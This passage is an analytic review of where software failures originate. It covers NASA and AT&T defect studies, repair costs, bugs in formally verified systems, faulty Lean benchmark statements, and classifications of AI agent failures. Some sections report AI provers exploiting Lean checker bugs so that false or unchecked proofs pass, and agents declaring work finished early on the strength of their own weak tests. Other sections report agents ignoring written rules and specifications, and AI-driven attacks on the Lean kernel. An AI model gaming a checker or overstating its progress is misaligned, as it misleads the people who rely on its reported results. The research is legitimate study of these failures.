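Whether the solar panel belongs in a count of requirements failures is debatable. The software had no requirement to cope with a damaged panel, but it was acceptable until the panel broke, which changed W. Lutz and Mikulski point out that people did not always fix the thing that had broken. They also found it hard to see how requirements work before launch could have prevented these changes, although they thought more thorough hazard analysis would help somewhat.

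Lutz and Mikulski then compared flight with testing. *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* used 326 reports from tests of the twin Mars Exploration Rovers, and *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) expanded this to 463. Lutz and Mikulski adapted IBM's Orthogonal Defect Classification, which records when an anomaly appeared, what triggered it, what people fixed and what kind of fix they made. It has no separate entry for the stage at which the mistake began. Each author classified every report independently, and they discussed any disagreements. Neither worked on testing or operating the spacecraft.

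| What happened | Testing, 463 reports | In flight, 189 critical reports |
|---|---|---|
| New requirement, and a change to the software | 46 | 11 |
| New requirement, and a change to operating procedures | 3 | 7 |
| People misunderstood a requirement, and the project improved the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| People misunderstood a requirement, and the project changed nothing | 26 | 4 |
| Total | 80 (17%) | 25 (13%) |

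In testing, many of the new requirements concerned timing or starting conditions. One component, for example, had to wait until a motor had finished its first movement. In flight, the projects handled seven new requirements by giving operators a procedure to follow. This avoided the risk of changing critical software on a distant spacecraft, but it relied on operators following the procedure every time.

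In the bottom two rows of the table, the software met its requirements, but people expected something else. One tester assumed a telemetry channel reported a counter's current value, but it reported the highest value so far. Another expected a switched-off unit to reject commands, but it carried them out when it restarted. On one spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument cover. These cases are evidence of poor communication, but none shows that anybody asked for the wrong thing. Without those two rows, the share of reports that involved requirements falls to 11% in testing and 10% in flight.

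The categories also seem to have shifted between the two papers. The earlier set of 326 test reports had 67 that led to no fix, while the later set of 463 from the same project had only 64, presumably because some reports were reclassified.

In the earlier invented example of 100 faults, the requirements share rose sharply after testing because tests removed mostly coding faults. There is no such rise here. If the true shares in testing and flight were equal, a difference at least as large as that between 17% and 13% would occur by chance about 20% of the time. The two sets are also not closely comparable, because one has all the reports from a single project and the other has only critical reports from seven. Lutz and Mikulski suggest that testing had done a good job of removing requirements defects before launch. They also mention Fenton and Ohlsson's finding that the program modules with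 the most faults before release had the fewest afterwards. If that is common, faults found in testing are a poor guide to the faults that users will meet.

### A large system with few requirements faults

Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, found a much lower share. They surveyed the people responsible for closing problem reports on one release of an AT&T system with at least a million lines of code. Respondents attributed 4.9% of the reports to requirements, 10.6% to design and 18.2% to coding. Most of the rest were duplicates, faults in the tests or test equipment, and "no problem" reports, in which a user had misunderstood a system that was working properly.

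The figures have several weaknesses. About 68% of the questionnaires came back, and management did not allow the authors to check the answers. Respondents filled in the questionnaires between one and nine months after finishing the repairs. AT&T's system also tracked problems only from the start of testing. Developers who noticed a bad requirement during design dealt with it informally and did not log it.

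Perry and Stieg sent a second questionnaire asking for the underlying cause of each design and coding fault. Omitted or incomplete requirements accounted for 5.4% and ambiguous requirements for 2.0%. Another 17.8% came from "lack of knowledge", which meant that the developer did not realise there was something they needed to know. In some of those cases the missing knowledge may have been a fact about the environment that belonged in M.

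The combined results of the two surveys depend heavily on the counting rule. The shares below are calculated from Perry and Stieg's percentages, assuming the second survey is representative of all design and coding faults.

| Counting rule | Requirements share |
|---|---|
| Reports put down to requirements, out of all reports | 5% |
| The same reports, out of those put down to requirements, design or coding | 15% |
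| Also counting design and coding faults caused by omitted or ambiguous requirements | 21% |
| Also counting those caused by lack of knowledge | 36% |
| Also counting every "no problem" report, and adding these reports to the total | 57% |

The last rule is too generous, because many of the "no problem" reports concerned interfaces or other matters, but it has some basis. Perry and Stieg attribute these reports largely to informal and out-of-date documentation, and Lutz and Mikulski counted similar misunderstandings as requirements discovery when they thought people could repeat them. The 21% in the middle row seems the most defensible estimate, because it includes only faults that the person who handled them traced back to the requirements.

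### Why the shares differ

| Source | What the share is a share of | Share involving requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Perry and Stieg | All reports from testing one release | 5% |
| Perry and Stieg | Reports put down to requirements, design or coding | 15% |
| Lutz and Mikulski | 463 reports from testing the Mars rovers | 17% |
| Lutz and Mikulski | 189 critical reports from spacecraft in flight | 13% |
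| Lutz and Mikulski | The 44 of those that changed flight software | 25% |
| Lutz (1993) | 209 safety-related errors from testing Voyager and Galileo | Most, if interfaces count too |

Some of this variation comes from what was counted rather than from how well the requirements were written. The same 11 new requirements make up 25% of the changes to flight software but only 6% of the critical anomalies. AT&T's first figure is likewise lower because its total includes duplicates and test-equipment faults. Severity also matters, since Lutz's highest share is for errors that could have endangered a mission, whereas the AT&T log included errors of every severity.

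Interface faults are harder to classify. Lutz and Mikulski summarize the 1993 study as finding that most of the critical anomalies in testing "involved requirements or interfaces", but their summary gives no separate figure for requirements. According to Perry and Stieg, Basili and Perricone found that 39% of the faults in a medium-sized system were interface faults, and an earlier study by Perry and Evangelist put the figure at 68% for a large real-time system. Several older fault studies, including one by Endres, had no separate category for interfaces. An interface fault can come from a wrong specification, a false assumption about the other component or a coding error, so converting an interface share into a requirements share requires going back to the original reports.

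*Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* analyses 588 reports of requirements defects from a Bosch project that lasted four and a half years. That is about 130 a year, so people were still finding problems with the requirements long after the project began. But the study covers only requirements defects, so the 588 could be most of the project's faults or a small fraction of them.

None of the shares in the table above supports the common claim that more than half of all software defects begin in requirements. The AT&T log gives a majority only under the most generous rule, and Lutz's study gives one only for safety-related errors, with interfaces included. The claim may come partly from confusing defects with accidents. But HSE's share for accidents was also below half, at 44%, and its cases were probably not typical.

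There is fairly good evidence for the more modest claim that well-funded projects, with professional testers and formal reviews, were still finding missing and misunderstood requirements during the final tests and, in the spacecraft projects, after launch. These usually made up between a tenth and a quarter of the faults found, and there is some evidence that the share is higher among the most dangerous faults.

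### The cost of late repair

A second common claim is that mistakes become far more expensive to fix the longer they go unnoticed. This is one of the main arguments for spending time on requirements before building anything. Steve McConnell, a writer on software development, gave the usual reasoning that changing one sentence in a requirements specification can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation. According to *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021), all four undergraduate textbooks its author checked teach that the cost rises exponentially.

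Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are delayed issues harder to resolve?*, looked for the data behind this. Nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or to his related work. Four popular later sources, with more than 14,500 citations between them, relied on it. Boehm had drawn his rising curve from 1970s data on large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. None of the four studies published its data points, and in two it is unclear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money.

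Menzies and colleagues found only five later sources with evidence from real projects, along with some workshop reports and smaller studies. The results vary enormously.

| Evidence | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM | Defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on |
| Nortel, 1995 | Exponential rise from system testing to repair in the field |
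| Five NASA projects, 2004 | A curve that matches Boehm's |
| 19 organisations with mature processes, 2007 | Exponential rise, apparently based on a survey |
| Small projects, in data from Boehm himself | A flatter curve than for large projects |
| Some non-critical defects at NASA's Johnson centre | 1.2 hours early in a project, 1.5 hours late |
| Hughes Aircraft, more than 66,000 defects | Apparently no exponential rise, and not always a rise at all |

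The raw data are missing on both sides, so nobody can check the ratio of 137 or the Hughes figures, whose published tables are partly obscured. Perry and Stieg write that AT&T's internal cost data agreed with Boehm's, but they do not give the data.

Menzies and colleagues therefore ran their own test on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. In the overwhelming majority of their results, issues fixed long after they were introduced did not take significantly more time to resolve than issues fixed sooner. They suggest the effect may have been real in the 1970s, when programmers worked with punched cards, and may have faded as programming languages and tools made existing code easier to change. It may still occur in some kinds of projects.

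This result needs careful reading because Menzies and colleagues count a late repair as "very much more" difficult only if it takes longer than the repairs in all the earlier phases added together. If average repair times in four successive phases were one, two, three and four hours, the last would not qualify, even though it is four times the first, because the earlier three add up to six. Times of one, two, four and eight hours would qualify. The definition suits a test of exponential growth, but a project manager might well care about a smaller increase.

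All 171 projects also used a development method called the Team Software Process. Two of the authors work for the organization that created and promotes it. The authors argue that the method mainly helps teams record their work and could not have eliminated such a widespread effect by itself. That is plausible, but teams that carefully log their issues may well be better than average at fixing them too.

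The Shape of Code's *increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) points to a modest increase in repair time, based on about 7,000 defects from a single project. It models repair time as growing roughly with the square root of the number of phases between a mistake and its discovery. On that model, a mistake that survives for four phases takes about twice as long to fix as one that survives for one phase, and a mistake that survives for nine takes about three times as long. The author knows of only two datasets that record how many phases a mistake survived, and one of them is tiny.

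The AT&T survey provides another rough check on whether requirements mistakes are harder to repair. Perry and Stieg converted its four bands of repair time into one, three, 15 and 30 days. On that scale, design and coding faults caused by an omitted requirement took an average of 7.0 days to fix, those caused by an incomplete design took 6.5, and those with no stated underlying cause took 4.1. Faults caused by ambiguous requirements took longest, at 9.4 days, but the printed breakdown for that row adds up to only 85%, so the figure may be wrong. Faults from requirements mistakes seem to have taken only about twice as long to repair as those with no stated underlying cause. Nearly all of these faults were found in testing, so the survey cannot show how long the same repairs would have taken after release.

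Even a reliable figure for repair time would omit most of the cost of a late discovery. Adding a range check to Ariane 5's software would have been a small job at any stage, but the major cost was the loss of the rocket. Menzies and colleagues measure the effort of resolving an issue, so their result does not contradict the case for finding requirements mistakes early to prevent harm. It does weaken the argument that early requirements work reliably pays for itself through lower repair costs. If better tools did flatten the curve, AI agents that can rewrite code and tests in minutes should flatten it further by making known mistakes quicker to fix, but this would not make unknown mistakes easier to notice.

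## What still fails when the implementation is proved correct

Using a defect log means trusting somebody's judgement about whether a mistake began in the code or in the requirements. Software with a machine-checked proof partly avoids this problem. Its developers write S in a formal language and prove that P satisfies it, and a program called a proof checker checks every step. If the checker is sound, P cannot violate S in any world that M describes. Any remaining failure must come from R, S, M, the checker, or code that the proof does not cover.

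### Sixteen bugs in three proved systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that have to keep their data consistent while machines crash and messages go missing. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to implement. The team spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs in the proved systems and found none, but found 16 bugs elsewhere.

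| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | |
| Interface between the proved code and the network, disk or operating system | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that one read would deliver a client's whole request, and crashed when it got part of one |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving program crashed, a build tool reported that the software had passed |

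The interface bugs all came from mismatches between what the proved code assumed and what the surrounding code or libraries did. Chapar's algorithm, for example, assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can drop or duplicate messages. Another bug crashed Verdi when a recovering server had missed more than 500,000 requests, because a function generated from proved code ran out of memory, which the proof did not cover.

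In terms of the proof, these 11 bugs are false assumptions in M, but a user could just as well call most of them ordinary coding mistakes in the unproved part. Classifying failures therefore still takes judgement, even with a proof. The share that counts as failures to say what was wanted is 13% if only the two specification bugs are included, and 81% if the false assumptions are included too.

The IronFleet specification bug had not yet caused harm, because the code discarded duplicate requests even though S did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this check by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, since the guarantee, as they understood it, did not include discarding duplicates. The two sides disagreed about I, and a proof could not resolve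 that disagreement.

Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four systems without correctness proofs, including the widely used ZooKeeper and Cassandra. Only 12 of the 555 bugs (2%) were in the protocols, while 230 were in storage on a single machine and 160 in management tools. They warn against comparing bug counts between prototypes and mature products with far more features. Still, the sample suggests that the proofs eliminated a difficult but uncommon kind of bug.

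Tests of compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, gave a similar result. Fonseca and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the CompCert bugs were in its unproved front end, and its proved optimisation stages had none.

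That article is mainly about lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that nothing would reveal that the code was proved, and then set a Claude agent to attack it. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program more than 105 million times on malformed and random inputs. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on. The ten agents had proved nothing about the part of the library that reads archives, and the Claude agent found that a 156-byte file could crash it if the file's stated data size was several exabytes.

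These tests looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so they are weaker evidence that the library gives the right output. The agents' proofs address that more directly. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so a customer who had asked only for it could have received a proved library that compressed nothing. Lean-zip's other proofs do cover the compression format itself.

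### Theorems that do not say what was meant

In pure mathematics there is no runway or network for M to describe wrongly, so the main thing to check is whether the formal statement matches the intended one. This check matters more now that AI can write proofs quickly. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days.

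A reader can leave the proof to the checker but has to read the statement and every definition it relies on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof, but it still accepts the statement as well-formed.

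Other statements take far longer to check. Stating the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom's AI proved in Lean, takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports never having met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups among them. The best evidence that the statement is right, Xena argues, is that Axiom's system proved it.

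Sometimes the theorem formalized in code is openly different from the paper's main theorem. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of those cases (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the main theorem was checked.

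*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes another mismatch, between a written proof and its Lean version. Its main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. It shows that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. The Lean proof is valid by itself, so it still establishes the theorem, provided that the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, but it does not verify the written argument.

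*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) is the largest search for wrong statements. It audits five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to score AI provers. The checking programs produced 4,833 findings across 13 released versions, which contain about 10,000 problems, counting duplicates. Most findings are warnings, for example that a formula might divide by zero. In 398 cases, the programs produced a certificate of a definite fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

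Neither number is an error rate. Half of the certified faults (199) come from a single benchmark, ProverBench, and concern axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof and that a prover could cite instead of doing the work. FormalMath, by far the largest benchmark, has 141 certified faults among 5,560 problems, or about 2.5%. That is probably too low as an estimate of wrong statements, because the programs recognise only mechanical faults and cannot tell what a problem's author meant. The audit includes several kinds of mistake:

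- A problem about 997 points in a plane asks for a proof that the midpoints between them include at least 1,991 different points. The Lean version did not say that the 997 points were distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint.
- Another problem compares two sets, which should be {2, 5, 10, …} and {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so that the first lies inside the second. The Lean version used natural numbers, for which subtraction stops at zero (2 − 3 = 0). This turns the second set into {5, 10, 17, …}, which lies inside the first.
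- A problem about a repeating sequence of letters calls its shortest repeat length N. The Lean version said that no number below N was a repeat length, but zero is below N, and every sequence matches itself when shifted by zero places. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, which made the theorem trivial to prove.
- An olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal. The Lean version dropped the second half.

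The first two mistakes make a problem impossible, and the last two make it too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified faults and gave both versions to two small AI provers. Neither prover solved any of the faulty versions, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. On another benchmark, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

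This limits Xena's argument that a successful proof is evidence for the statement. A proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make a theorem false, but not against those that make it weaker or empty. For instance, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved one of Paul Erdős's problems in a weaker form than he intended, and nobody noticed the mistake until the proof turned out to be trivial.

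Auditors can also misjudge a statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a linear algebra exercise as faulty because its Lean version omits the condition that a space is finite-dimensional, which they say the result requires. The result also holds in infinite dimensions, given the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library uses freely. The Lean statement is therefore true and more general than the textbook's.

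### When the checker is wrong

A proof closes the evaluation gap only if the proof system itself is correct. In 2026, people and AI systems found several bugs in Lean that violated this condition.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the false proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, the core program that decides whether a proof is valid. Someone could have used the same bug to prove any statement. The false proof also passed nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had fixed about a week earlier. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after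 they received a report of the kernel bug.

More followed in September, when the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed fixes for three kernel soundness issues that developers found by using AI to attack the software. The same release dealt with a bug that the security company Trail of Bits had used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that Lean can evaluate a function from its logical definition or by running compiled code. For one function that cuts a piece out of a text, the two methods gave different results when the requested position was extremely distant. The definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code gave the whole text. A proof could use both results and so reach a contradiction.

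The false proof depended on trusting compiled code, not on a kernel bug, and listing its axioms in Lean would have shown an extra one for that trust. The July bug was more serious because it was in the kernel.

Mathematicians are unlikely to trigger bugs like these by accident. To reach the July bug, someone had to send the kernel a specially built definition, bypassing the part of Lean that normally checks such definitions first. An AI system that is rewarded whenever the checker accepts its work may be more likely to trigger such bugs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on an earlier bug. Lean reported no error, although the kernel had never checked the theorems.

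Experts disagree about how much a second checker helps. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with one of OpenAI's models had found more kernel bugs, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. These were deliberate attacks rather than errors in real proofs, so Paulson's observation may still stand, but they are a reason to run an independent checker as well as the kernel.

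In October, Lean began to ship with a kernel that Claude had written and proved consistent under close human supervision. According to De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), users still have to trust the set theory that the proof assumes, as well as the compiler and runtime that turn the kernel into a working program. The old kernel checked the proof that the new one is consistent. To guard against compiler bugs, Lean also includes a version of the new kernel written in Rust.

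### Why nobody can certify the outer gaps closed

Better checkers help with the evaluation gap, but not with the requirement gap or the model gap. Krentsel and colleagues give separate reasons why nobody can generally certify that either of the latter two is closed in an open, changing world.

To certify that the requirement gap is closed, someone would have to show that R permits exactly the behaviour that the responsible people would accept in every situation that matters. One way would be to record their verdict on every possible run of the program. But people can often judge a case without being able to state the rule behind their judgement, and they change their minds as they see more cases. Someone may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an AI agent has paid one out. Listing every situation would also require a complete description of the world, so the model gap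 would have to be closed first.

Another way would be to replace the people with a predictor of their verdicts. A predictor trained on past verdicts might match all of them and still be wrong on new cases. If the predictor were a formal rule instead, it would have to capture how people apply unstated knowledge and revise their views, and nobody knows how to write such a rule.

Certifying that the model gap is closed would require showing that M leaves out nothing important, which nobody can do by reasoning from M alone. A more detailed description of the world is a larger M, which could also omit something important. Testing in the real world avoids M, but many conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to try, and others have not happened yet. The world also changes, sometimes because people have deployed P.

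Krentsel and colleagues make an exception for bounded cases. Suppose people only want an 8-bit adder to output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs x and y, under fixed rules of Boolean logic. There are 65,536 pairs, R can specify the property exactly, and M can include every pair. Both gaps can then be certified closed, but only for that property. If someone also cares about the adder's speed, power use or behaviour at high temperatures, R and M have to grow, and each addition may introduce a new gap.

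They mention mathematics as another bounded domain where people can narrow the gaps, or close them for specific properties. The Lean benchmarks show that somebody still has to do that work. The person or AI that wrote the statement had every fact needed to see that 997 points might coincide.

The general argument that no one can certify the gaps closed is persuasive, but it doesn't show how large they are. No engineer can certify that a load calculation has left nothing out, yet most bridges stand. People can also narrow a gap without being able to certify it closed. Fonseca and colleagues found all 16 bugs in parts of the systems that typically amounted to a few hundred lines of code, and the testing tools they built could detect 13 of them. One tool deliberately breaks the program and checks whether it still meets the specification, which is how it rediscovered IronFleet's missing requirement.

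### A rising share is not a rising number

As in the earlier example of 100 faults, removing mostly coding mistakes raises the share of failures that begin elsewhere. If there are 44 specification failures and 15 implementation failures, matching the percentages in HSE's incident records, cutting the implementation failures tenfold reduces the total from 59 to 45.5.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
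| Specification failures | 44 | 44 |
| Implementation failures | 15 | 1.5 |
| Total | 59 | 45.5 |
| Specification share | 75% | 97% |

The specification share rises from 75% to 97%, although the number of specification failures stays the same. The total falls by only 23%, and even perfect code would reduce it by only 25%. HSE attributed 41% of incidents to other causes, such as maintenance and later changes. If those stay constant too, the same improvement in code cuts all incidents by 13.5% and raises the specification share from 44% to 51%.

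These sums assume that the number of specification failures stays at 44, which may not hold. Cheaper code may lead people to build more systems. With twice as many systems and the same failure rates, there would be 88 specification failures and three implementation failures, for a total of 91, up from the original 59. But trying to prove a program correct often exposes mistakes in its specification. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite studies of industrial projects in which such mistakes were a substantial fraction of the problems found during proof attempts. If catching them halved the specification failures, the total would drop to 23.5. The specification share would be 97% in the first case and 94% in the second, even though the first has almost four times as many failures.

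## Traces of AI agents working to requirements written by people

An AI agent leaves a trace, a log of the commands it ran, the files it changed and often the reasoning it wrote along the way. Researchers can read the trace to find where a failure began, whereas the AT&T survey relied on what programmers remembered months later. Several teams have classified agents' failures this way, and their headline figures suggest that most failures begin before coding starts. The stronger claims about human projects also place most failures there, but the two sets of findings are only partly comparable, because an agent that skips a stated requirement has made a different mistake from a customer who stated the wrong one.

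### A thousand unmet requirements

In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents rebuild 50 existing Python packages from scratch, each from a document listing about 50 requirements. The team picked ten packages from each quarter between early 2024 and early 2025. An AI model drafted each requirements document from the package's code and README, and people then reviewed and revised the draft.

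The agents ran on two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three arrangements: a single agent, a developer followed by a tester, and a designer followed by a developer and a tester. The best combination, Pro with a developer and a tester, met 53.5% of the requirements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also marked each requirement three times, and a requirement counted as met only if it passed all three times. Three graduate students marked 546 of the same requirements. The model's verdicts matched each student's on 76% to 84% of them, and the students' verdicts matched one another's on 78% to 88%.

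The team then randomly sampled 1,000 unmet requirements from the Pro runs, covering all three arrangements. An AI model suggested a category for each, and people refined the suggestions.

| What was wrong with the result | Share |
|---|---|
| The feature was missing altogether | 32.4% |
| The feature was only partly there | 18.1% |
| The feature was there but behaved wrongly | 34.1% |
| The feature relied on another that was broken or missing | 15.3% |

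Zeng and colleagues give 21.7% for partly built features in their text but 18.1% in their table. Only the 18.1% figure makes the shares add up to 100%, allowing for rounding.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly by omission rather than by implementing things wrongly. That conclusion depends on counting partly built features as omissions, because wrong behaviour is the largest single category. They also attribute both kinds of failure to poor comprehension of the requirements, yet elsewhere they suggest that Pro tended to stop early and declare the job finished. An agent that stops early may still have understood the requirements.

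They also assigned each failure a root cause. Planning accounted for 55.8% of failures, made up of requirements the agent overlooked (27.9%), requirements it misread or oversimplified (22.2%) and unworkable architecture (5.6%). Execution accounted for 38.6%, and more than half of that came from features that depended on other features that had already failed. Inadequate verification accounted for only 5.7%, but all 1,000 failures got past whatever checking the agents did. The agents' own tests passed 93% of the time, compared with 60% for tests adapted from the original packages.

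The arrangement with a designer may have inflated the planning share. It left the most requirements unmet, and if the sample reflected that, it contributed about 42% of the 1,000. With Pro, adding the designer cut the share of requirements met from 53.5% to 32.8%. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the developer agent treated the design as authoritative even where it departed from the requirements document, which the developer also had. If so, R was sound, but part of it was lost when an agent wrote S.

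Repeated runs give some evidence that the requirements documents were not usually at fault. The team ran each arrangement three times with Pro. With a developer and a tester, 796 requirements were met in all three runs, and another 526 were each met in only one. Those 526 were evidently clear enough for an agent to satisfy, although marking errors may account for some of them.

### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

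Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several agents share a task. One of these, ChatDev, simulates a software company, with agents acting as chief executive, programmer and tester. The team derived 14 types of failure from an initial 150 traces and named them the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The paper's latest version, from October 2025, applies MAST to 1,642 traces from seven systems, with an AI model doing most of the labelling. Each category total below is the sum of the shares of its failure types.

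| Category | Share of all labels | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 24% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

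On 15 traces, the human labellers agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The AI labeller's agreement with people was 0.77. These good scores show that labellers can recognise the 14 types consistently, but they don't show that the types explain why a task failed. Some labels are also common in successful runs. In one small comparison, the label for disobeying the task specification appeared in 33% of the successful runs of a system called MetaGPT and only 17% of its failed ones.

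Finding the point where a trace went wrong is harder still. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 whole traces and asked it to mark the errors. Only 29% of the places it marked in one set of traces, and 7% in another, matched errors that human annotators had found. The researchers work for Deepchecks, whose own method scored above 80% on both sets, so they had an interest in the comparison. Still, the low match rates are a reason to be cautious about any failure origin that an AI model assigned without close human checking.

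### Newer models

The nearest 2026 counterpart to MAST is *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), which identifies 20 failure types from more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Its agents act for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. When one agent passed work to another, it often dropped, narrowed or broadened its principal's constraints, such as a price ceiling. No agent in any trace checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Some agents showed a false belief about the environment by reporting that documents were "not provided" when they could have asked another agent that had them.

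Two 2026 studies of coding agents attribute a smaller share of failures to omission than Zeng and colleagues did. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, 13 of 263 failures (4.9%) came mainly from leaving out a case that the task had disclosed. Wrong behaviour or interfaces caused 27%, and code that would not build or run caused 26%. *CrossSWE*, whose tasks span several code repositories, attributes 25% to 29% of failures to incomplete implementation for three of its five models, but inconsistency between repositories was at least as common for all three.

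These figures don't show that newer models omit less, because the studies set different kinds of task and define omission differently. The mix of failures also varies between current models on the same tasks. In *WideSWE* (2026), Claude Opus had edited every repository it needed to in 68% of its failures, while Gemini often identified necessary work but didn't do it.

One failure still tends to lead to others, as in Zeng and colleagues' sample. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten recent models chains of 20 requests, each starting from the code the agent had left after the previous request. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. Requests that built on broken code failed about twice as often as those that built on clean code. The models completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests,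 but on average only 51% of the chains.

*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of agents on requirements that people really wrote. It uses 100 proposals, averaging about 5,000 words, that open-source developers wrote before anyone implemented them. The best of 28 agents completed 14% of the tasks. The agents' biggest problem was failing to find all the code that had to change. Peng and colleagues then gave three agents a list of the files involved and the interfaces to build, both taken from the human solution. Success rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, to at most 34%. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in turning the requirements into a workable specification, though some of the gain may have come from telling the agents which names the hidden tests expected.

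### Disobeyed requirements and wrong ones

In an earlier version of MAST, the system design category was called "specification issues" and accounted for 42% of failures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes that label and figure. None of the category's five types refers to a bad specification, and the two that mention specifications are about disobeying one, but a reader could easily take the figure to mean that 42% of agent failures come from bad specifications.

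Cemri and colleagues report that when a user asked ChatDev for a version of the word game Wordle with a new word each day, it wrote a program that used a fixed list of words. When asked explicitly for a game without a fixed word bank, ChatDev again produced a fixed list. The first request was arguably vague, but the second was not, so the program P failed to satisfy a sound specification S.

They note that disobedience can have deeper causes, including poor prompts and badly designed roles. Rewriting the role descriptions raised ChatDev's success rate from 25% to 34%, with the same model and the same user requests. Adding a check of the finished program against the overall task raised it to 41%. These rates correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks, so the evidence is weak. Role descriptions are also a kind of specification, written by the system's designers for its agents, and they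 can be faulty even when the user's requirement is sound.

In other studies, agents simply did not follow the rules they were given. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) cites evaluations in which agents complied with individual project rules only 80% to 86% of the time. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes agents that split up an employee's leave despite a written policy that days off should be consecutive. It also describes agents that looked up a company's profit-margin rules correctly but then did not apply them.

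A MAST label can also hide a faulty requirement. In one trace, a maths problem about ribbon and gift bows left out the amount of ribbon. The solving agent correctly replied that the problem was unsolvable, and its partner kept telling it to continue. The MAST label is a failure to recognise when to stop, but an engineer would trace the failure to the problem statement.

The table below sorts both sets of labels by the engineering stage where the mistake began.

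| Stage | Zeng and colleagues' root causes | MAST types |
|---|---|---|
| R misstates or omits what people want | No match | No match. Failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) comes closest |
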